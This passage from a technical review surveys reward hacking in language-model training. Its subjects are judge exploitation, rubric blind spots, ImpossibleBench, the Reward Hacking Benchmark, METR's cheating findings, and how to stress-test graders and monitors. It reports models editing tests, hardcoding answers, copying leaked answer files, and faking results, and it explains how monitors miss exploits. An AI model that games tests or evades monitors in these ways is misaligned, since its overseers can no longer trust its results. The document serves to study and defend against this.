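| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

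The third column gives false positives as a share of all criteria, although the paper calls these figures false positive rates. If the answers met about 30% of the criteria, as the panel's scores suggest, GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate in science was about 28%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the reference reward levelled off. In medicine, the reference reward rose from 0.246 to a peak of 0.379, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the two rewards rose together. The exploitation rate rose similarly in medical runs that used the weak judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem wasn't limited to the smallest policy.

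The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more often. If 39 of 100 new credits are undeserved at first and 39 of 60 are later, the rate rises from 39% to 65%. Trainers should therefore also track undeserved credits as a share of all criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps, using a stronger judge from another model family and prompts unlike those in training. In real runs, several biases overlap and it is hard to tell when gaming starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid these problems by planting known biases in the judge.

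HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, gave similar results. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The loss is given as 25% in the paper's text, but the scores in its table give the lower figure.) With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges, including the panel members, with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They used macro-F1, a score that weights accuracy on passes and fails equally. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80, so part of GPT-OSS-120B's 15–28% exploitation rate may come from disagreements in which the panel was wrong. GPT-4o-mini scored modestly lower on these fixed answers, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but the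 difference was much larger in training.

The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of cases, a judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors.

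Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and measure how much less likely the policy is to produce those answers without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's requirements without seeing them. Its best value came within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak in all four main runs, while the weak judges' training reward didn't show when to stop. The measure depends on the rubric, so it can't reveal a requirement that the rubric omits.

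### When the rubric omits what matters

Even a perfect judge can only enforce the criteria in the rubric. To test for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the final medical model trained using GPT-OSS-120B. The three panel models compared the two models' answers to 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without it. By majority vote, 432 questions had a clear winner both times. Of these, the panel preferred the trained model on 373 when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 355 when it did not.

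The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to accuracy checks or to things an answer should avoid. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the "include this" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

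Answers that met more of the "include this" criteria also tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the share of incorrect claims was no higher, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims. This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics to test the cause.

The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either, because they were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A user who wants every possible diagnosis might prefer the trained model. The study had only one training run per setting, so it can't show how much the results vary between runs.

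Overall quality fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one. By GPT-5.4's ratings, it fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one in medicine, and by 0.31 and 1.65 in science. But a second rubric isn't a sufficient check. During training with the strong judge, the HealthBench score of the model's answers rose by almost half, while the panel's overall rating of those answers, given without a rubric, fell from 4.64 to 4.41. About three quarters of HealthBench's weight goes to things an answer should contain, so it shares much of the training rubrics' blind spot.

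## How are gameable graders found, and how often do models game them?

Mahmoud and colleagues found their judge's weaknesses by training a model against it and watching the panel's scores fall behind the judge's. Trainers can find many weaknesses with less effort by submitting worthless outputs to the grader, giving models tasks that no honest solution passes, counting how often models use known shortcuts, and comparing scores on visible and hidden checks.

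### Submitting worthless outputs before training

A grader should give its lowest score to an output that contains no work, such as an empty file, fluent filler or a list of every plausible answer. Before training starts, a trainer can write a few dozen such outputs, score them, and compare each score with the policy's average on the same prompt. If honest attempts at a hard prompt average 0.2 and a page of filler gets 0.3, GRPO and RLOO will reinforce filler as soon as the policy produces it, even though 0.3 looks low.

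Models can pass simple checkers without doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a machine-learning task whose checker confirmed only that a model file existed and that a report contained three numbers. One of the models tested passed by submitting an empty file and making up the numbers.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, attacked their own reward before using it to train a model that reasons in Greek. The reward had up to five automatic terms, covering the correct answer, the language of the reasoning, the requested final line, finishing within the length limit and, on some prompts, obeying an instruction to reason in a particular language. The 28 attacks included answers with no reasoning, filler at normal and ten times normal length, and long lists of numbers given in the hope that one would match.

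The attacks exposed three exploits in the draft reward. In one, fluent text with no calculation earned full marks. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then required the reasoning to contain an intermediate value other than the final answer. They didn't set a minimum length because padding would satisfy it.

Attacks on the reward could not reveal one fault, because it lay outside the reward's own logic. In a pilot run, the training program called the reward without the language instruction, so the language term silently scored zero. The program now will not start if the run's prompts contain no language instructions, and it checks afterwards that the instructions reached the reward.

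In the final run, the share of answers without the requested last line fell from 24.1% to 2.5% on a held-out test. After training on random rewards, it was 22.1%. Nobody trained a model on the draft reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the three exploits would have done. Passing the 28 attacks also doesn't show that the reward would resist an untested one.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

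*ImpossibleBench* measures cheating without having to judge each program, by using tests that a correct program can't pass. For example, if a prompt asks for the median of a list but one test expects the median of 1, 2 and 3 to be 3, any program that passes the suite must have broken the specification. To build the benchmark, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had a language model alter the tests of two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value, and in the "conflicting" version, two tests contradict each other.

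An altered test might still accept honest work by accident. To catch this in SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered test suite on the original developers' fix and on an empty patch, and dropped the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They did not run this check on LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

Models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, and they had strict instructions to stop and report any faulty test. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the simpler one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Models cheated in four ways: editing the tests, changing how the program compares values, giving different results on repeated calls, and recognising particular test inputs. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's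 models used all four methods.

Small changes to the setup had large effects. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with the strictest ones. The loosest prompt told models to pass all the tests, so some may have interpreted it as giving the tests priority. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated over 85% of the time with a prompt that mentioned only the specification and a ban on editing tests. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting models stop and flag a problem reduced the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

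Hiding the tests from models cut cheating to almost zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only kept models from editing them without lowering those scores, but models could still write code for particular inputs.

These rates measure how often a model cheats when it can't succeed honestly. They don't show how often it cheats on tasks it could solve, or whether a trainer's own tests have a loophole. A trainer could mix a few impossible tasks into the training prompts and watch for passes, but should exclude them from the updates, because any reward for passing them would reinforce cheating.

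### Counting the use of known shortcuts

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark measures gaming on tasks that models can solve honestly. Its four families of tasks are processing data, investigating server logs, speeding up code and rebuilding damaged files. Each has six steps. The model gets a command line, a Python interpreter and up to 15 minutes per task, and its instructions don't mention cheating. The shortcuts come from ordinary testing practice, such as leaving the grader's files where the model can read them, rather than from weaknesses Thaman added on purpose.

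The benchmark records every command and every file that the model reads or changes. Fixed rules then sort exploits into six types:

- finding the answer in nearby files
- tampering with the evaluation
- skipping or faking required steps
- exploiting the way the grader reads outputs
- writing solutions for the visible checks only
- disrupting the grading

A separate program recomputes the correct results on hidden data. Thaman ran 13 models on standard tasks, then on harder ones that had the same shortcuts but more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks.

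| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
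| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Success rates are a poor guide to gaming. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded almost equally often, but o3 used a shortcut in about one run in eight. Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero suggests that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts. The two models share an architecture and initial training, but V3's later training relied mainly on example answers and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

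All 13 models gamed the grader more often on the hard tasks, where a successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Thaman attributes this to shortcuts becoming more attractive as honest work gets longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise from zero to 1.8% could be chance, but chance can't explain an increase in all 13 models.

Chaining tasks together also seemed to increase gaming, which rose sharply at five steps. The fifth step is the first one that the model can't check for itself. But Thaman ran only five chains of each length per model, or 65 per length across all models, so the average rate of 8.1% at five steps reflects gaming in only about five chains. The true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 17%.

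Securing the environment reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). The fixes included stricter output checks, protected grading files and less access to files that the task didn't require. A trainer can make most of these fixes without changing what gets rewarded.

The small differences near the top of the table deserve little weight. Thaman's upper limit of 1.3% for the two models with no exploits corresponds to about 275 scored runs per model. In 275 runs, one exploit would be 0.4% and two would be 0.7%, so a rate of 0.6% can't come from simply counting exploits. The models are also old, since the newest is Claude Opus 4.5.

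### Comparing visible and hidden checks

A trainer who has no list of shortcuts can still detect gaming by looking for a gap between visible and hidden scores. For the earlier group of median-finding programs, which mostly looked up stored answers, the pass rate would drop from 100% on the visible lists to 25% on new ones.

A gap can come from an ordinary bug rather than gaming. Solution D mishandles lists of even length, so it fails a hidden even-length list even though it passes the visible ones. Like Zhang with the leaky Python tests, the trainer can check whether the gap grows during training and read some of the programs that cause it.

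The absence of a gap doesn't prove honesty either. In one of Thaman's examples, o3 had to extract certain records from a large log, but it found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. The output was correct, so it passed the hidden check. Only the record of which files o3 had opened revealed the shortcut.

### Detecting the start of gaming during training

A policy may discover exploits that nobody tested for before training, so trainers also look for gaming during the run. Researchers can test detectors in CHERRL, an environment that Wang and colleagues built with planted biases, because the scores from its two judges show when gaming began. One judge scores the answer against the rubric. The other adds 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, praise for itself or a certain layout. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the first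 judge's score separately.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks from the VerInstruct dataset and medical questions from HealthBench. They planted one bias in each of eight runs. They defined gaming as starting when the gap between the total and the clean score was large enough and the feature was common enough among high-scoring answers. Because any cut-off is arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of cut-offs and used the starting step that came up most often.

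Gaming developed in six runs. The researchers then tested detectors that had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the clean scores. The table compares their best detector, a language-model agent that can search the log and run calculations, with a simpler monitor that reads the policy's reasoning one step at a time.

| Task and planted bias | Gaming began at step | Agent's estimate | Reasoning monitor's estimate |
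|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessings | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent was off by an average of 20 steps, mostly because of the layout run, where gaming started gradually and different cut-offs put the start anywhere from step 301 to 443. A single answer with a blessing looks harmless, so a monitor that never compares early answers with late ones can easily miss the trend. The agent does compare them, but it needs some later answers first, which limits its use as an early warning. All six runs contained gaming, so this test doesn't measure false alarms.

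The planted biases also made the model worse. Training with the clean judge raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also relies on a language-model judge, the scores of some of the gaming models barely fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that this judge may also have favored the behaviors those models had learned.

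### Sensitivity to form and to content

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, flag individual answers instead of dating the start of gaming. Their Evaluator Stress Test makes five versions of an answer with a different layout and five with different wording or only the key information. It measures how much the judge's score drops on average in each case, $\Delta_{\text{form}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$, and computes

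$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{form}}}{\Delta_{\text{form}} + \Delta_{\text{content}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. An answer with $G$ above 0.6 counts as gaming. In one of their examples, a clear summary has a form sensitivity of 0.08 and a content sensitivity of 0.15, so $G$ is 0.35. A repetitive answer full of headings and bullet points has sensitivities of 0.31 and −0.12. The judge scored it 8.2 out of 10, while people gave it 5.1. Its $G$ is 1.6, although Akter and colleagues describe the measure as lying between 0 and 1.

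The ratio can also be high when both effects are too small to matter much. The content versions, like the form versions, have to keep the original meaning, so a good judge should give them nearly the same score. If a judge's score drops by only 0.02 for a new layout and 0.01 for a paraphrase, $G$ is 0.67 and the test flags the answer. A trainer should therefore look at the size of the form effect as well as the ratio.

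Such a detector can be measured by its precision, the share of flagged cases that are really gaming, and its recall, the share of gaming cases that it flags. Akter and colleagues report a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% on language-model tasks with 1,200 human-labelled examples. These figures match the best of their eight combinations of task and judge, and the averages over all eight are 72% and 76%. The results come from combining the stress test with two other detectors, one of which tracks how closely the judge's scores agree with people's.

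The reported precision is 78.4% and the recall 81.7% across 15 simulated games and control tasks, but these figures are little evidence of how well the stress test itself works. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) had already reported the same two numbers in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* for six detectors, none of which compares form with content. Two of the six use the true reward, which trainers of language models rarely have.

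The stress test also misses most exploits that don't depend on layout. By itself, it caught only 12% to 18% of answers that gamed the judge through confident falsehoods, flattery or invented citations. Tracking agreement with human ratings caught 67% to 71% of them, but that requires people to keep rating answers during training.

### What precision means when gaming is rare

About 17% of the language-model examples were gaming, which is far more than a trainer would expect early in a run. If $g$ is the share of outputs that game the reward, $R$ the recall and $F$ the share of honest outputs that the detector wrongly flags, then

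$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,g}{R\,g + F\,(1-g)}$$

Akter and colleagues report an $F$ of 6.2%. The table keeps $R$ at 78.6% and changes only how common gaming is.

| Share of outputs that are gaming | Gaming flagged, per 10,000 outputs | Honest outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% | 1,344 | 514 | 72% |
| 5% | 393 | 589 | 40% |
| 1% | 79 | 614 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 619 | 1% |

If the gaming rate is 1%, about nine of every ten flags are false alarms. The control-task figures give almost the same result, a precision of 12%. A stricter setting of the stress test, with 71.3% recall and a 3.1% false alarm rate, has a precision of only 19%.

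The total number of flags is more useful than any single flag. If gaming rises from 1% to 10% of outputs, the share of flagged outputs rises from 6.9% to 13.4%, which is easy to see in a batch of several thousand. The trainer can then have people read a sample of the flagged outputs. Comparing flag totals works only if the false alarm rate stays constant. A shift towards honest answers with more headings could raise that rate, and so also increase the share of flagged outputs.

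### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Gaming can make measurements of a model's ability almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Forkast reports that METR counted as cheating any use of bugs in the test environment or of forbidden strategies, such as extracting information about hidden tests.

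The estimate depended on what METR did with those runs, according to Research & Development World.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (95% interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Leaving cheating runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. That assumption is doubtful because leaving them out discarded data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement.

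Even the lowest estimate may be too high, because it counts any cheating that METR failed to detect as success. A trainer who wants to know whether a reward has improved the target capability faces the same problem. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 20. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if those tasks are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A trainer should choose the rule in advance and report all three results, since a growing gap between them is a sign that cheating is increasing.

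### Why measured gaming rates are usually too low

A test can count only the gaming that its rules recognise. Thaman read 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no missed exploits. But that result is consistent with exploits in up to 7% of unflagged runs, and at that rate the rules would have missed as many exploits as they found. False alarms inflate the count, though Thaman also checked 50 flagged runs and found that only three had been flagged wrongly.

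A model also has to be able to carry out an exploit. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each planted feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, blessings and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the layout. Gaming spread more slowly in the layout run than in the others, and doubling or nearly halving the bonus barely changed how fast it spread. A stronger model might have exploited the same flaw much sooner. Skill alone doesn't determine how often a model cheats, though, since the newer Claude models in *ImpossibleBench* cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

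Whether a policy games its grader also depends on how much it searches. In two of the eight CHERRL runs, the policy never learned to game the judge, although the bonus was just as large. Wang and colleagues think the features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find them in time.

An exploit that a model tries once in 1,000 attempts has a 24% chance of appearing in 275 test runs. In the 16,000 rollouts of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's training run, it would appear about 16 times. If it earned a high reward, training would make it more common. A rate of zero in a short test is therefore weak evidence about a long run. The trainer should report the rate along with the number of attempts, the instructions and the model, and repeat the test with a stronger model and harder tasks.

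### Testing a monitor before adding it to the reward

Trainers can use a detector to penalise the outputs it flags. Akter and colleagues tried this along with other measures, such as switching judges, and the share of comparisons in which people preferred the trained model's answers rose from 52.1% to 60.4%. But a detector that affects the score becomes part of the proxy reward, and the policy can learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding gaming.

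Even if a monitor catches some cheats, cheating may still get a higher average reward than honest work. Zhong and colleagues found that language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.1, and a cheat scores 1 if it escapes detection and −1 if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 42% of cheats, the average reward for cheating is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, which is higher than for honest attempts. If it catches 65%, the average is −0.30.

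Even 65% might not be enough, because monitors tend to miss the same kinds of exploit each time. If the monitor never catches one kind, that kind earns an average reward of 1, and training will favour it however well the monitor catches the others. In Thaman's tests, 28% of the exploits by models with readable reasoning came with no stated justification, so a monitor that looks for one in the reasoning would miss them. False alarms are also a problem, because if 1% of outputs involved gaming, about nine in ten penalties based on the stress test would fall on honest outputs.

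The trainer should therefore test the monitor in the same ways as the grader. Before training, the trainer should run it on known exploits of every type and on honest answers from the current policy, and report the detection rate for each type separately. During training, a second detector or a hidden check that doesn't affect the reward can show whether gaming has declined. If the monitor's flags disappear while the gap between visible and hidden scores stays the same, the policy has probably learned to evade the monitor.

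## Do tests made before training predict the result of training?

Trainers test a reward's accuracy, stability and resistance to gaming to predict which reward will produce the best model. Researchers can check whether the tests predict this by running a validation study. They train copies of one starting policy on several rewards, keeping the prompts, training method and settings the same. They then measure each trained model's true performance with a reference standard and correlate the results with the rewards' scores on the earlier tests.

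A correlation describes the whole set of rewards, but a trainer usually picks only one. Shang and colleagues therefore also report the regret from picking the reward with the highest test score:

$$\text{regret} = 100 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{best}}$ is the largest rise in true performance from any of the rewards, and $R_{\text{chosen}}$ is the rise from the chosen one. If the best reward improves the model by 6 points and the chosen one by 4.5, the regret is 25%. The regret exceeds 100% if the chosen reward makes the model worse. A test can have zero regret and still have a low correlation, because zero regret only requires ranking the best reward first.

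### Nine rewards and 12,190 human votes

The 2024 study behind Preference Proxy Evaluations measured success by people's votes. Frick and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then scored every answer with nine reward models. For each reward model, they paired the top-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-ranked one and trained a copy of Llama on these pairs. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

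Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models and three unmodified ones. The table shows the resulting ratings alongside each reward model's average accuracy on the benchmark's pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

| Reward model used for training | Accuracy on correctness pairs | Rating after training |
|---|---|---|
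| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 61% | 1189 |
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as released) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

For four of the nine reward models, the trained model rated no better than the starting model. The ratings have a margin of error of about ten points, and the whole range is narrow. On the usual scale, a gap of 44 points means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time.

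The benchmark's measures reached a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings. Accuracy on human votes predicted the ratings better than accuracy on correctness pairs, perhaps partly because the test votes, like the ratings, came from Chatbot Arena. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker domains predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings, but the researchers had picked popular, high-scoring reward models from that benchmark, so this result applies only to differences among top models.

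Nine rewards are too few to establish any of these figures precisely. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, so the data can't show that worst-domain accuracy is a better predictor than the average. The researchers also tried seven measures on each of seven categories of prompt, 49 combinations in all, on the human votes alone. If all 49 were unrelated to the ratings and to each other, the best would still reach 0.77 about 30% of the time. The real measures overlap, which lowers that chance, but the highest of many correlations is usually an overestimate.

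The correlation between the two columns in the table also depends heavily on a single reward model. It is about 0.60, but falls to about 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B. Frick and several of his co-authors had built the Athene reward models, so a replication with other rewards would be valuable.

### Ten reward models with known amounts of label noise

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, also from 2024, used a synthetic setting to get more comparisons from fewer training runs. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels reversed for each. They optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each reward model, once with best-of-$n$ sampling and once with PPO. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs of true and proxy rewards.

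For each combination, they calculated the share of the possible gain that the proxy achieved:

$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised against the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised in the same way against the true reward. The result is 1 if the proxy works as well as the true reward, and negative if it makes the policy worse.

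The correlation between this share and the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.64 for PPO, so accuracy explained only about 41% of the variation with PPO. The researchers call the relationship weak. That seems harsh for correlations of this size, but proxies with similar accuracy often gave quite different results.

They also checked where the policy trained on the most accurate proxy ranked among the nine, scoring it 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-$n$ and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 expected from picking a proxy at random. Choosing by accuracy is clearly better than guessing, but it often misses the best proxy. The 90 combinations involve only ten reward models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent results would.

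The study also tried using five answers per prompt instead of two, which raised the rank correlation for PPO slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67. Calibration error was almost useless as a predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.06. Matching the test to the subject helped in some cases. Accuracy on code was the best predictor of PPO results on code, with a correlation of 0.53. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of only 0.15 with PPO results on mathematics, compared with 0.61 for best-of-$n$. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO because every update changes the same network.

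### Best-of-16 and PPO with the same rewards

In 2025, Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with both uses of a reward. For the first, they sampled 16 answers to each question in seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, and each of 113 reward models picked one answer per question. The accuracy of these picks correlated at 0.87 with the models' average RewardBench 2 scores. Because there were so many models, the 95% interval is narrow, from about 0.82 to 0.91.

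The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model that had been trained to imitate good answers but had not had preference training. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but most of the 16 answers from those models were correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked. The correlation of 0.87 may therefore not hold for a strong policy on easy questions.

For the second use, they trained the same Tulu model with PPO on 17 rewards. Its average on nine tests was 54.1 before training.

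| Rewards | RewardBench 2 score | Test average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine decent rewards from the Tulu line, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three deliberately bad rewards from the Tulu line | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| Two rewards from the Tulu line, trained on different prompts | 66.7, 65.6 | 57.0, 58.5 |
| Three rewards built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9, 71.9, 69.4 | 54.5, 55.8, 56.4 |

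Among the nine decent rewards, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference to the trained model. The highest-scoring reward, built on Llama, improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while the best reward improved it by 6.6. Choosing by benchmark score would therefore have meant a regret of 94%. Choosing the same way among only the nine matched rewards would have meant a regret of 14%, and even the worst of the nine would have meant only 18%.

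Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to the mismatch between reward model and policy. They conclude that a trainer should "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model from the policy's own line. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share the same pretrained base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem in this experiment. The researchers got the same gap with a weaker KL penalty, but they used only one policy, so it isn't clear how general the effect is. They also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which would hide any later decline.

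Their published scores show how much a correlation depends on which rewards are in the comparison.

| Rewards included | Correlation with best-of-16 results | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The 12 that match the policy's line and prompts | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Those 12 without the three bad ones | 0.72 | −0.26 |
| All 17 without the three bad ones | 0.66 | −0.72 |

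Leaving out three rewards that nobody would use changes the correlation for PPO from 0.72 to −0.72, while the correlation for best-of-16 stays positive throughout. The benchmark can clearly identify terrible rewards, but in this experiment it didn't help choose among the decent ones for PPO.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Ranking accuracy might predict training poorly because it counts errors that have no effect. As explained earlier, an answer that scores below the policy's average usually becomes less likely, even if its score is wrong. In April 2026, Shang and colleagues used this idea to define harm-aware accuracy. For a set $S$ of prompts $x$, each with a better answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$, it is

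$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in S} \mathbb{1}\Big[\, r(x,y^-) < \max\{\, r(x,y^+),\ \bar r(x)\,\} \Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The term $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's own answers, which the researchers estimate from ten samples per prompt. Without $\bar r(x)$, the formula would give ordinary ranking accuracy.

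Suppose a policy's ten programs for the median prompt have an average score of 0.60. In the test pair, the correct program scores 0.30 and the wrong one scores 0.40. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because the wrong program scores 0.20 below the average and training would discourage it. If the wrong program had scored 0.70, both measures would count it as an error.

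The correct program also scores below average in this example, so training would discourage it even more strongly than the wrong one. That does little damage if the policy also produces correct programs that score high, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't account for whether it does. Harm-aware accuracy is also never lower than ordinary accuracy, and a reward that scored every test answer below the policy's average would get 100%, however badly it ranked them. It therefore makes sense to report both measures.

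Shang and colleagues tested harm-aware accuracy by training four language models, with one to three billion parameters, with each of 13 reward models. They used RLOO and ran every combination three times. They treated ArmoRM's scores as true performance and also used ArmoRM to decide which answer in each test pair was better. The table shows the Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct results for five of the 13 reward models.

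| Reward model | Published RewardBench 2 score | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Not available | 85.0% | 93.0% | 0.374 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 30.6 | 77.8% | 87.8% | 0.329 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64.8 | 86.4% | 92.6% | 0.278 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.1 | 79.6% | 89.0% | 0.238 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 39.0 | 82.8% | 89.2% | 0.220 |

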